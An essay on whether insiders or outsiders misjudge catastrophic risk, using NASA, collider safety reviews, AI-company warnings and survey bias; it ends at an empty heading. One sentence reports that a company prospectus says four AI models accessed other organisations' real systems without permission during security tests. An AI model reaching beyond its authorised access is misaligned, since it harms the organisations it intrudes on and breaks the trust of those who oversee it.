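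In his 1988 memoir, Feynman describes asking three engineers and a manager to write down the chance that an engine failure would cut a flight short. Two engineers' answers came to about 1 in 200, and the third's was 1 in 300. The manager wrote that he couldn't quantify it. When Feynman pressed him, he gave 1 in 100,000.

NASA flew the Shuttle 135 times and lost two orbiters, Challenger and then Columbia in 2003, which is about 1 in 68 flights. If the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 had been right for every flight, the chance of losing two or more would have been 39%. If the managers' estimate had been right, the chance would have been about one in a million.

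The engineers were also too optimistic, at least about the early flights. Shortly before the fleet retired, NASA's Shuttle safety office in Houston reassessed the risk across the whole programme. *Shuttle Risk Progression*, NASA's summary of such an analysis, explains that it applied an up-to-date risk model and 30 years of flight experience to earlier missions, starting with the first. *Re-assessing Risk Assessment* (Westgard, 2011), quoting the newspaper Florida Today, gives the results as a 1 in 9 chance of disaster on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16, the last of which was the Challenger disaster. On those figures, NASA should have expected to lose two or three Shuttles in those 25 flights, and had only about a 6% chance of losing none, but it lost one. The analysis had the benefit of hindsight, since by 2011 people knew about faults that no engineer had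 found in 1981.

Feynman thought the managers might have exaggerated the shuttle's safety to keep government money coming, or might have believed their own number, which would mean they had barely talked to their engineers. There is some support for the second explanation. GAO's *Space Shuttle*, a 1996 report by Congress's auditors, says that before the accident managers tended to handle potentially serious problems themselves instead of reporting them to their superiors. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the launch records for years, concluded that managers had gradually come to treat damage to the booster seals as normal because the flights kept returning safely. Feynman compared this to Russian roulette, in which surviving the first shot "is little comfort for the next", as quoted in Motherboard's *The Challenger Disaster's Minority Report*. So an organisation that benefits from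 a low estimate can produce one without anyone in it lying.

Challenger may make insiders look worse than they usually are. Governments hold inquiries after accidents, and seldom after projects that go well, so the best-documented cases are the ones in which the managers were wrong. Apollo is a case from the same agency that went the other way. In the early 1960s General Electric calculated that the chance of landing a man on the Moon and getting him home was under 5%. According to an article by Trudy Bell and Karl Esch in IEEE Spectrum in 1989, NASA's administrator feared that the number would do irreparable harm if it got out, and he stopped that kind of calculation. Six of the seven attempted landings then succeeded. NASA had buried the estimate for a bad reason, but the estimate was also far too gloomy. (The habit of not calculating carried over to the Shuttle, which NASA built without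 any way for the crew to escape during launch.)

### Physicists checking their own experiments

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether an atomic bomb might get hot enough to make nitrogen in the air fuse, in a reaction that would spread through the entire atmosphere. His colleague Hans Bethe soon found mistakes in the reasoning. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full calculation in a secret report dated August 1946, a year after the first three bombs exploded. They found that heated air would always lose energy by radiation faster than the reactions could supply it. But they ended the report by calling further work highly desirable, because the argument was complex and the experimental evidence was poor.

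Only people with clearance to work on the atomic bomb could check whether it would ignite the atmosphere, and they thought they were in a race with Germany. They correctly concluded that it would not. But their laboratory, Los Alamos, later made a serious error about which materials would react in a hydrogen bomb. It expected its 1954 Castle Bravo bomb to yield about 6 megatons, but the bomb yielded 15 because the designers had overlooked a reaction involving a common form of lithium.

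In 1999, as Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was finishing the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which would smash gold nuclei together, a reader asked Scientific American whether such a machine might create a black hole. The theorist Frank Wilczek replied that it wouldn't, but he mentioned another far-fetched possibility, a strangelet, which is a hypothetical lump of matter that might convert everything it touched into more of itself. A British newspaper ran a story about a machine that could destroy the planet, and Brookhaven's director asked four physicists for a safety review. They included Wilczek and Wit Busza, who led one of the collider's experiments.

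The panel found theoretical reasons to rule out a disaster. It also pointed out that cosmic rays have been hitting the Moon at comparable energies for billions of years without destroying it. Three physicists at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, used a similar argument to put the chance of a strangelet catastrophe below 1 in 50 million.

Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, converted the reviewers' risk limits into expected deaths, which they had not done. With six billion people alive, a limit of 1 in 50 million allows 120 expected deaths, and the Brookhaven panel's most cautious limit, about 1 in 100,000, allows 60,000. Kent calculated that if society treated colliders as it treats other radiation hazards, the risk would have to be below about 1 in 10^15 per year, even without counting future generations. These are upper limits and the theoretical case for safety was strong,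 so he wasn't claiming that a catastrophe was at all likely. He objected that physicists had called the limits reassuring when no regulator would have.

The physicist Francesco Calogero wrote in 2000 that most of the colleagues he had talked to seemed to care more about public relations than about stating the facts objectively. By 2007 CERN was finishing a more powerful machine, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). Its chief scientific officer told Elizabeth Kolbert of The New Yorker that officials had instructions to say that the probability of the LHC ending the world was zero, not that it was very small, because Wilczek's remark about strangelets had shown them that candour could cause trouble.

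The LHC was the main example behind Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's warning about tiny probabilities in *Probing the Improbable*. They split the probability of disaster according to whether the safety argument is sound:

P(disaster) = P(disaster if sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a safety argument implies a one-in-a-billion risk of disaster. If one such argument in a thousand has a fatal flaw, and a disaster would have a 1 in 10,000 chance when the argument is flawed, the risk from a flawed argument is 1 in 10 million. That is a hundred times the stated risk, and lowering the argument's own estimate won't reduce it. The 1 in 10,000 is a guess, because nobody knows how likely a disaster would be if the experts had misunderstood the physics. Ord and his colleagues concluded that the safety report shouldn't settle the question by itself, not that the LHC was dangerous.

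A second argument that fails independently of the first does lower the floor. If it also has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, both fail one time in a million, and the second term falls to 1 in 10 billion. CERN's 2003 safety report had relied on tiny black holes evaporating at once, as Stephen Hawking predicted, although nobody has ever seen one evaporate. In 2008 Steven Giddings and CERN's Michelangelo Mangano added a second argument. They argued that even if the black holes didn't evaporate, cosmic rays would already have made the same ones in dense stars such as white dwarfs, and any dangerous ones would have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. CERN wanted its collider to run, but its physicist helped to produce the argument that critics had been missing. Because the argument was public, other physicists could check it without trusting CERN, which is harder to do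 with a bare probability.

### Paying people to keep quiet

AI companies have the usual reasons to play down danger, and at least one also tried to stop former staff from criticising it. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and that people who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused, though he thought this would cost him about 85% of his family's wealth. After the story came out, OpenAI dropped the terms and said it would not take back anyone's shares. Kokotajlo told The New York Times that he put the chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70%, an estimate that might never have reached a newspaper if he had signed.

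In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that ban criticism over risks, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with boards and regulators, and not to punish people who go public when other routes have failed. They pointed out that whistleblower laws mostly cover illegal conduct, and much of what worried them was legal. Six of the 13 withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

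### Does alarm sell?

Critics of the same companies think they profit from fear. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) uses historian of technology Lee Vinsel's word "criti-hype" for criticism that both feeds on hype and adds to it. The argument is that a machine able to end humanity must be extraordinarily capable, and therefore worth an extraordinary investment. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, reasons that a technology able to wipe out civilisation can surely handle work emails. Shendruk adds that worry about extinction draws attention away from the harm AI is already doing and from the question of who gets to regulate it. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report another version in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, that the companies want rules only dominant firms could cope with.

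None of this requires anyone to lie, so the researchers' sincerity doesn't refute it. Richard Seymour, writing in Jacobin, doesn't doubt that the people giving warnings mean them, and Serazio thinks the warnings help sell the product whether or not anyone intends that. A company could employ both frightened and relaxed people and find that the frightened ones do it no harm when they talk.

Timing is a bigger problem for the argument. Seymour himself recounts that fear of AI was part of the case for founding OpenAI in 2015, when it had no product to advertise. It did have donors to attract, but telling them that AI might kill them was an odd way to sell a technology they hadn't asked for. Dangerous industries mostly avoid advertising their risks, as airlines do with crashes. Weapons makers do advertise how destructive their products are, but their customers want destructive products.

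### 1,171 signatures and a resignation

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It warns that once AI can do AI research, its capabilities might grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control it, and it asks the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately slowing progress. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The statement contains no probability and doesn't mention extinction. Some signatories added much blunter comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" and said that people must coordinate to survive.

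Jacob Coxon posted his warning on 8 September, the day he resigned from Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science, gave the "more than 10%" figure in a reply to him. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, added that more senior employees were generally more concerned. A few hours before Coxon's post, Aidan Clark, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, wrote that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast, according to Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026).

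Constantin (2026) reports in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that scientists at OpenAI backed Coxon, while a senior Pentagon official dismissed the warnings as a "doom loop". Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, who works outside the companies and used to run safety at the US government's AI testing centre, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

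On 26 October, Anthropic published the prospectus for its share sale, which warns investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company acknowledges this concern among its own staff and doubts whether the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophic accident. According to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), the prospectus also says that four of the company's models accessed other organisations' real systems without permission during security tests.

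### Who spoke, and what it cost them

If companies mainly suppress warnings, we would expect the warnings to come from former or anonymous employees, and those employees to suffer for giving them. If warnings are mainly advertising, we would expect employees who hold shares to give them openly, without harm to their careers, and especially before a share sale.

| Warning | Did they still work there? | What it cost |
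|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, May 2024 | No | He expected to lose most of his family's wealth |
| *A Right to Warn*, June 2024 | Five of the 13 did | Six felt they had to hide their names |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Yes | Probably little, since some of their bosses signed |
| Coxon, September 2026 | No | Shares he would have owned two months later |
| Hubinger and Marks, September 2026 | Yes | Nothing that anyone has reported |

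The 2024 warnings look like evidence that AI staff were being suppressed, but most of the 2026 ones don't. People who once needed anonymity now sign statements alongside their chief executives. Coxon's account of how executives talk to the press suggests some remaining pressure towards mild language, and the July statement has the careful wording of a text that more than a thousand people had to agree on. Even so, the assumption that AI staff were afraid to speak was out of date by 2026.

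The advertising account fits Hubinger and Marks better, since they spoke openly less than two months before the prospectus came out. It fits Coxon poorly, because he had been at Anthropic for four months and its staff must stay six before they own any shares. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, quotes him saying he had nothing left to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He still owns shares in OpenAI, which would presumably benefit from the same hype, but that is a roundabout way to make money. His resignation is good evidence that he means what he says, but no evidence that he is right. He is also one person out of a large staff, and the public heard about him because he was worried enough to quit.

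Marks's remark about seniority is little help in choosing between the explanations, because they all predict the pattern it describes. Senior people own more shares, so they gain more from hype. They also know more about unreleased models. At a company founded partly out of fear of AI, the people who joined earliest were probably already the most afraid when they joined.

The charge about incumbents fits the July statement only loosely. Leading companies would gain from rules that kept every company at its current position, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, notes that Anthropic won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. But the signatories include the chief scientists of Meta AI and of Thinking Machines, a start-up, and neither company has a lead to protect. A researcher who sincerely believed that slowing down alone was pointless would also ask for such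 rules.

The State of AI, a small news site, argued in September that Anthropic could talk about existential risk with little consequence until it had to write the risks down in a prospectus that its officers sign. When the prospectus came out, it had about 69,800 words of risk factors, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. This length is weak evidence of how much danger Anthropic sees, because shareholders can sue a company for leaving out a risk but rarely sue because it listed too many. Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers and is not considered an existential threat, used 50,400 words.

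The filing's treatment of extinction is more informative. Mowshowitz, who is himself worried about AI, found that it mentions existential risk only briefly, treats controlling AI as an ordinary problem, and considerably plays down the danger. Anthropic's chief executive puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10–25%. If the company talked about extinction mainly to attract investors, it would have had good reason to emphasise the risk in the one document written for them. It emphasised the risk less there than its employees do on social media. This isn't conclusive, because lawyers routinely cut colourful language, but it's the kind of difference that the suppression account predicts.

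### Believers and crackpots

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) compared researchers inside AI companies with researchers outside them. Severin Field, who also ran the survey of 111 AI experts, and his colleagues interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. They asked about AI that automates AI research and the runaway improvement that might follow, rather than about extinction. Twenty of the 25 called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to it, while academics more often saw major obstacles.

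Everyone still working at a frontier company said that colleagues discussed these scenarios regularly and that the company encouraged it. One of them had the impression that people in universities couldn't talk about such things for fear of losing funding. An academic described a similar atmosphere, in which raising the subject risked getting you mocked as "a bit of a crackpot". Another said that academics think you don't know enough if you aren't criticising. So in AI the pressure to sound unworried seems to be stronger among people who don't run the hazard, whereas at NASA it came from the people who did.

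Company researchers also told the interviewers that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for the frontier labs. This differs from the filter that keeps frightened people out of dangerous work. Someone who thinks AI will soon be immensely powerful has a reason both to join a company that builds it and to estimate a high risk of catastrophe, so a lab can end up full of people who are more alarmed than average by the technology they are building. Sceptics in the study preferred a financial explanation, that companies have an incentive to exaggerate what their systems can do because they answer to investors instead of peer reviewers.

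The interviews don't show which explanation is better. The researchers invited 182 people and 25 agreed, ten of them through recommendations and professional contacts, and only one person sorted the answers into themes. But one answer is some evidence against the financial explanation. A professor from China said that companies there are very focused on applications and just want to make money from AI, and that people on Chinese social media don't believe in an intelligence explosion. Chinese companies need customers and investors as much as American ones do, so if predictions of catastrophe were simply good for business, some Chinese companies should be making them by now.

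## Do outsiders underestimate catastrophe?

An academic who mentions runaway AI risks being called "a bit of a crackpot" by colleagues who treat calm as the sensible default. Most critics of the published estimates also treat it as the default, listing the biases of people who worry and using everyone else as the yardstick. In contrast, Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, reviews errors of judgement that psychologists have repeatedly found in experiments and suggests that several of them lead people to underestimate the danger of extinction. As the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute he is hardly neutral, but most of the experiments are other people's and have nothing to do with AI.

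His main argument is an analogy with floods. People on flood plains often refuse flood insurance even when a subsidy makes it cheaper than the risk justifies. The geographer Robert Kates suggested in 1962 that people prepare only for floods as bad as the worst one they remember. Dams stop the small floods, so people take fewer precautions, and the rare big floods then do enough harm to raise the average yearly damage. He argues that because nobody remembers an extinction, everyone's idea of the worst case is too mild.

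He also argues that humanity could die out in any of several ways, and that people tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely things will happen. If seven independent events each have a 10% chance, the chance of at least one happening is 52%. But people make the opposite mistake with a single detailed story. In the early 1980s Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would also be broken off. The second group gave higher probabilities, although two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone. Someone who reads a step-by-step story about an AI takeover may therefore overestimate the chance of that story and still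 underestimate the total chance of extinction.

### The worst flood anyone remembers

Floods also provide some of the best evidence for normalcy bias, the habit of expecting things to go on as usual. In July 2021, floods killed 189 people in Germany. *Performance of the flood warning system in Germany in July 2021* (Thieken, Bubeck and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,315 residents of the two worst-hit states. About a third had received no warning. Of those who had, 85% did not expect very severe flooding, and about as many said afterwards that its size had greatly surprised them. ClimateChangePost's *A flaw in classic approach to flooding* adds that locals had coped with a "100-year flood" in 2016, the kind of memory Kates had in mind.

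The warnings were partly to blame, though. Only 9% of the people who got one found it hard to believe. But one local newspaper advised readers to keep doors and windows shut and move things in the cellar to higher shelves, and another told campers to be careful near rivers. Someone who believed that advice would have expected minor flooding. Parts of the region had also received warnings of heavy rain the week before, and no serious flood had followed. Although experience misled some people, those who had lived through earlier floods reported knowing better what to do in this one.

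Officials make the same mistake. One resident interviewed for *Explain the challenges of evacuation in floods* after another flood recalled, "We had never seen such a flood in our lives". Most of the managers hadn't been able to imagine such damage either, and many offices stayed open behind a few sandbags. Similarly, people in the focus groups of *Community responses to communication campaigns for influenza A (H1N1)* based their idea of the next pandemic on the mild one of 2009.

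People mostly respond to a warning by checking it. Mileti and Peek (2000), in *The social psychology of public response to warnings*, reviewed decades of research and found that people almost never panic. They ring relatives, turn on the radio, and may wait for a second, third or fourth official warning before they move. The big exception in their review is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, when more than ten times as many people left as the authorities had advised. Most of those who left blamed confusing and conflicting information.

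This research has a selection effect too. Researchers mostly study responses to warnings that were followed by a disaster, and in those cases everyone who stayed calm was wrong. If one in twenty severe flood warnings comes true, a resident who always puts the chance of a flood at 5% is perfectly calibrated, but she will be badly surprised every time her street floods. *Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions* quotes some people whose first response on Twitter to Hawaii's false missile alert in January 2018 was to ask whether the threat was real. If a missile had landed, their messages would now be a standard example of normalcy bias.

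*Public behaviour in response to the COVID-19 pandemic* says that most sources find people more likely to die from ignoring danger, or reacting slowly to it, than from overreacting. That's a good reason to evacuate early, but a count of deaths can't show whether people underestimate the probability of disaster, because ignoring a false alarm kills nobody. Finding out would take a record of all warnings, including false alarms.

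### Twenty thousand deaths

The COVID-19 pandemic is a better test, because people made numerical forecasts while it was under way. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) reports an April 2020 survey that put four questions to 2,086 members of the British public and 140 British experts, mostly statisticians, modellers and clinicians, with 19 epidemiologists. The median answers are below, with estimates of what had happened by the end of the year.

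| Question | Public | Experts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the UK | 20,000 | 30,000 | 75,346 |
| Infections in the UK | 250,000 | 4 million | 6.4 million |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 40 | 9.5 | 11.8 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 50 | 10 | 4.55 |

In the first two rows, the public underestimated deaths by a factor of nearly four and infections by a factor of about 25, which looks like normalcy bias. But the public also overestimated how deadly the virus was to those who caught it, by a factor of more than three in Britain and eleven worldwide, and people who expect life to go on as usual shouldn't do that. A simpler explanation is that the public had little feeling for how fast an epidemic grows and had read a great deal about people dying. The experts probably did well on the last two rows because they had seen early estimates of the fatality rate, which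 is an ordinary learning effect.

Both the experts and the public were also overconfident. Recchia and colleagues asked for a range that had a 75% chance of containing the answer. The experts' ranges contained the true number of deaths 36% of the time, and the public's did 10% of the time.

Specialists in America also made forecasts that were too low. McAndrew and Reich (2022), in *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, surveyed disease modellers every week from February to May 2020. The modellers' central forecasts for American deaths that year ran from 150,000 to a little over 250,000. The reported total was 336,802, which was within their uncertainty ranges. In the first four weeks, their forecasts of cases by the following weekend averaged about half the real number.

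People, including experts, do not always underestimate epidemics. Everyone remembers COVID-19 because it was so bad, but forecasts of the 2014 Ebola outbreak were too high. Recchia and colleagues mention a review of the published Ebola predictions in which four of the seven "best case" scenarios still had more deaths than occurred. An ordinary forecaster who had noticed only that experts exaggerated Ebola could easily have underestimated COVID-19.

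These errors were also about a disaster that had already started. If outsiders' estimates were four times too low in the second month of a pandemic, that is only weak evidence about whether they are too low for an event that has never happened.

### Luckier than average

Optimism bias is the tendency to think bad things are less likely to happen to oneself than the facts or the average would justify. In 1980 Neil Weinstein asked 258 students at an American university to compare their own chances of 42 events with those of their classmates. On average they thought they were more likely to own a home and like their first job, and less likely to have a drinking problem or an early heart attack. Some of them must have been right, but as a group they can't have better chances than their own average.

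Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn objected in 2011 that unbiased people can produce this result. Suppose 5% of people get a disease, and a test shows in advance who they are. If a hundred people who have taken the test compare their risk with the average person's, on a scale from −3 (much lower) to +3 (much higher), the 95 who are safe correctly choose −3 and the other five correctly choose +3. The mean answer is −2.7, which looks like strong optimism even though every answer is correct. Real people have family histories instead of perfect tests, which weakens the effect without changing its direction. If Harris and Hahn are right, people should also look too pessimistic about rare good events, and earlier experiments had found this.

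In 2011, Tali Sharot, Christoph Korn and Raymond Dolan asked 19 volunteers to estimate their own chances of 80 bad events, such as Alzheimer's disease or a robbery, and then showed them how often each event happens to people like them. On their second try, the volunteers changed their estimates more if the true rate was lower than their first estimate than if it was higher.

Punit Shah, Harris, Hahn and others argued in 2016 that the method can misclassify good news as bad. A non-smoker might think the average person has a 10% chance of lung cancer and that she has a 2% chance. If she learns that the average is 6%, the experiment counts this as bad news that should raise her estimate, because 6% is more than 2%. But she has learned that the disease is rarer than she thought, so she ought to lower her estimate. Shah and colleagues simulated unbiased people and got the same lopsided pattern.

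Neil Garrett and Sharot replied in 2017 that the asymmetry persisted when they adopted the critics' suggestions. In 2022, Jason Burton, Harris, Shah and Hahn ran the experiment with neutral events, which people neither hope for nor dread, and still found asymmetric updating. That is hard to explain by wishful thinking. People probably are a little too hopeful about risks they feel they control, such as drinking, but the critics have the stronger argument about Sharot's experiment.

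Even if optimism bias is as strong as its defenders think, it may not apply to extinction. Weinstein's students believed they would be luckier than other people, but no one can be luckier than others in an event that kills everyone. Surveys have also repeatedly found that people expect better things for themselves than for their country, so someone can be optimistic about their own future and still give humanity poor odds.

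Yudkowsky suggests a different explanation, that people find extinction so unpleasant to think about that they look harder for reasons it won't happen than for reasons it will. This is plausible and would lower their probability estimates, but he describes a motive without measuring its effect. Most of Sharot's design would be easy to adapt to extinction, but it requires the experimenter to tell volunteers the true rate, which is unknown for extinction.

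### Two hundred thousand birds

William Desvousges and colleagues asked people how much extra tax they would pay to put nets over oil ponds in which migrating birds drown. One group read that 2,000 birds died each year, another 20,000 and a third 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88. Psychologists call this scope neglect. Kahneman argues that people picture a single exhausted bird with its feathers soaked in oil and base their answer on how the picture makes them feel.

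Exxon paid for the study and stood to gain if surveys like it looked worthless, because they were then helping to put a price on the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. The questionnaire also told each group what share of all the birds was at stake, which was at most about 2%. Other studies find that people respond to scale, but weakly. In one that Yudkowsky cites, when the stated risk from chlorinated drinking water rose 600-fold, the amount people would pay to remove it rose only fourfold.

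None of this bears on probability. The questionnaire in the bird study gave the number of birds that would drown, so participants didn't estimate it. A person with complete scope neglect could give the same 5% chance of human extinction as a specialist and feel no worse about it than about a plane crash. Scope neglect therefore can't explain why outsiders give low estimates, if they do. It may help explain who joins the field, since most people aren't moved by the expected deaths from a 1% risk.

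In 2019, Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber ran experiments with about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States, based on a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. They asked people to compare three futures: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Nearly everyone ranked extinction as the worst, but only about a quarter thought the difference between 80% dying and everyone dying was greater than the difference between no catastrophe and 80% dying.

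This result is closer to the reverse of scope neglect, though people often cite it as an example. The first step is the death of 80% of humanity, four times as many people as the remaining 20% who die in the second, so anyone who counts only the dead should choose the first. To choose the second, a person has to count everybody who would have been born afterwards. About half of respondents chose it when asked to think about the long-term consequences, and about three-quarters did when told about a wonderful future that extinction would prevent. This suggests that the public understands the stakes when prompted but doesn't habitually think about future generations. That doesn't imply a bias in their forecasts.

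### Too many deaths from botulism

In 1978 Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic and colleagues asked Americans how many people die each year from each of 41 causes. People greatly underestimated deaths from common causes and greatly overestimated deaths from rare ones. Botulism, a kind of food poisoning, killed about two Americans a year, but people's estimates were in the hundreds. They thought accidents killed as many people as disease, when disease killed about 16 times as many, and wrongly thought murder killed more people than diabetes. In a follow-up, Barbara Combs and Slovic counted the deaths reported in two newspapers and found that people's errors closely tracked the papers' coverage.

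The usual explanation is availability, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. It predicts the opposite of normalcy bias only if examples of the disaster are easy to recall. There are no real examples of human extinction, and Yudkowsky uses availability to argue that people underrate it. But he also complains that reporters mention the *Terminator* films as though they were historical cases. Films may therefore give people examples of extinction to recall, although in most of them the world is saved.

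(Part of the botulism result needs no psychology. If people's guesses contain a lot of noise, the guesses for the rarest causes can hardly go any lower, so they will mostly err upwards. Extinction this century, if it is very unlikely, would get the same treatment.)

The same research group also asked people which of two causes of death was more frequent and what odds they would give on being right. When people gave odds of a million to one or more, they were right 90% of the time. Yudkowsky infers that when an expert calls a disaster a million-to-one chance without data or a well-tested model, the real odds are more like 20 to 1. That is too harsh as a general rule, because the questions had two options and some were tricky, whereas someone who says that no supervolcano will erupt next Tuesday has better grounds for confidence. But it is a fair warning about anyone who calls extinction from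 a new technology impossible or is 95% sure it will happen.

People also judge how risky something is by whether they like it. When Melissa Finucane and colleagues told volunteers about the benefits of a technology such as nuclear power, the volunteers rated its risks lower, although they had learned nothing about the risks. Yudkowsky admits that AI gave him no anxiety at all when he expected the most good from it. So enthusiasts probably underrate the danger of AI, and people who dislike it for its effect on their jobs or their children's homework probably overrate it.

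### Seventeen per cent are almost certain

Americans are no longer calm about AI, contrary to what the discussion above assumes. The Public First poll for Politico, run online from 13 to 15 September 2026 with 2,064 respondents, found that about two-thirds of adults saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI would destroy humanity. According to The Express Tribune, 17% called this "almost certain", 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% moderate. Respondents preferred pausing development to continuing it by 48% to 31%. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans* reported the same week that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, which is a much weaker claim than extinction. In a 2025 YouGov poll, around four in ten respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause "the end of the human race on Earth".

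These polls can't be compared directly because one was about risk, one about harm and one about concern, and a person can be very concerned about something she thinks improbable. The Politico poll also began five days after Jacob Coxon's warning, while headlines about a "more than 10%" chance were still fresh, so availability bias could have pushed the answers up. Or the public may have reasonably taken into account the news that people who build AI are afraid of it. About half of the respondents thought that the AI leaders who give such warnings believe them, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

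Taken literally, the answers are extreme. If "almost certain" means 90%, the 17% who chose it would alone bring the average American's estimate to 15%, about the same as the mean among AI researchers in 2023. But people use the same words for different probabilities. In 1939 Enrico Fermi dismissed a nuclear chain reaction as a "remote possibility". When Isidor Rabi asked what he meant by remote, Fermi said 10%, and Rabi replied that 10% isn't remote if we may die of it. Some of the people who told Public First that the risk was moderate may have had 10% in mind, or 1%, or no number at all. When the public is asked for figures, the answers vary widely with the format of the question.

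### Believing it and doing something about it

People can also judge a danger correctly and still do nothing. After a landslide killed 75 people in 2014, Hiroshima Prefecture ran a disaster education campaign, and the share of residents who had checked their shelters and escape routes rose from 13% to 57%. But during the heavy rains of 2018, 0.74% of people evacuated, according to *Can nudges save lives*. Not everyone needed to leave, but the campaign had clearly changed people's knowledge more than their behavior.

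Other people's calm is part of the reason outsiders underestimate catastrophe. In an experiment in the late 1960s, Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke seep into a room where volunteers were filling in forms. Three-quarters of the volunteers who were alone reported it, compared with 10% of those who sat with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky uses this result to answer people who ask why nobody is doing anything about an existential risk if it is real. Like the volunteers, they may be taking other people's inaction as a sign that there is no danger.

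Normalcy bias lowers the probability people give to disasters bigger than any they remember. It is the best argument that outsiders' estimates of extinction are too low, though much of the evidence comes from disasters that researchers picked because they happened. Availability bias and dislike of a technology raise estimates, and for AI they are probably the stronger influence on the American public at present. Optimism bias mostly affects how people judge risks to themselves. Scope neglect affects how concerned people are rather than the probability they give. The bystander effect mainly affects what people do, but it could also lower their estimates, because people who see that no one else is reacting may decide there is no danger.

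A critic who treats ordinary people's judgments as the unbiased standard therefore has to specify the hazard and the year, as does a worried specialist who dismisses those judgments. Yudkowsky himself warns against enjoying arguments about bias too much. He writes that any true but unwelcome idea will resemble some known bias, and that the first step in answering an opponent is to look for factual errors.

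## Who answers expert surveys, and who does not?

Surveys of a whole profession don't select respondents for their opinions, but members choose whether to reply, and most don't. The median estimate of 5% from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, probably the most quoted figure of its kind, comes from the 15% who replied. Such surveys may therefore be a less fair way to decide between worried specialists and calm outsiders than they seem.

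A survey's sampling frame is the list of people from which the organisers choose whom to invite. The 2023 survey's frame was everyone who had published the year before in any of six leading AI conferences and journals, and whose email address the organisers could find. A frame can bias the results even if everyone on it answers. This one left out engineers who build AI systems without writing papers, and anyone who had given up AI research because it frightened them.

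The response rate is the share of invited people who answer a survey. Non-response bias is the error that arises when the people who answer hold different views from those who don't. Item non-response is a smaller version of the same problem, in which someone completes most of the questionnaire but skips a question, perhaps the one about extinction. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* recounts that, of those who answered a question about machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half thought the risk negligible and most of the others thought it substantial. Michie's brief report doesn't give the number who skipped that question.

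### What a 15% response rate allows

Suppose that 15% of the people invited to a survey answer it, and that 40% of those respondents put some risk at 10% or more. Among everyone invited, the share who would put it that high is 6% if no nonrespondents agree and 91% if all of them do. Both extremes are absurd, but the survey's own data can't rule them out. If nonrespondents are half as likely as respondents to give such an answer, the share is 23%.

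The error follows a simple formula:

error = (1 − response rate) × (share among respondents − share among non-respondents)

In the last example this is 0.85 × (40 − 20), or 17 percentage points. A low response rate makes the error larger only if respondents and non-respondents differ in opinion. A survey with a 15% response rate is off by less than two points if non-respondents are only two points less worried. A survey with a 70% response rate is off by more than ten points if non-respondents are 35 points less worried.

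In 2008 Robert Groves and Emilia Peytcheva pooled 59 studies that had some information about the people who hadn't answered. They found that the response rate was a poor guide to the size of the resulting bias, which varied widely between questions in the same survey. The bias is largest when people's reasons for not answering are related to the question itself, as they may well be when the question is whether AI will wipe out humanity.

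A large sample doesn't correct for nonresponse. In 1936 the American magazine Literary Digest mailed about ten million ballots, got more than two million back, and predicted that Alf Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt, who won 46 of the 48 states. Medians are as vulnerable as percentages, because if more than half of the people invited don't respond, their missing answers could in principle put the median for the whole group anywhere.

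### The keenest groups were the most worried

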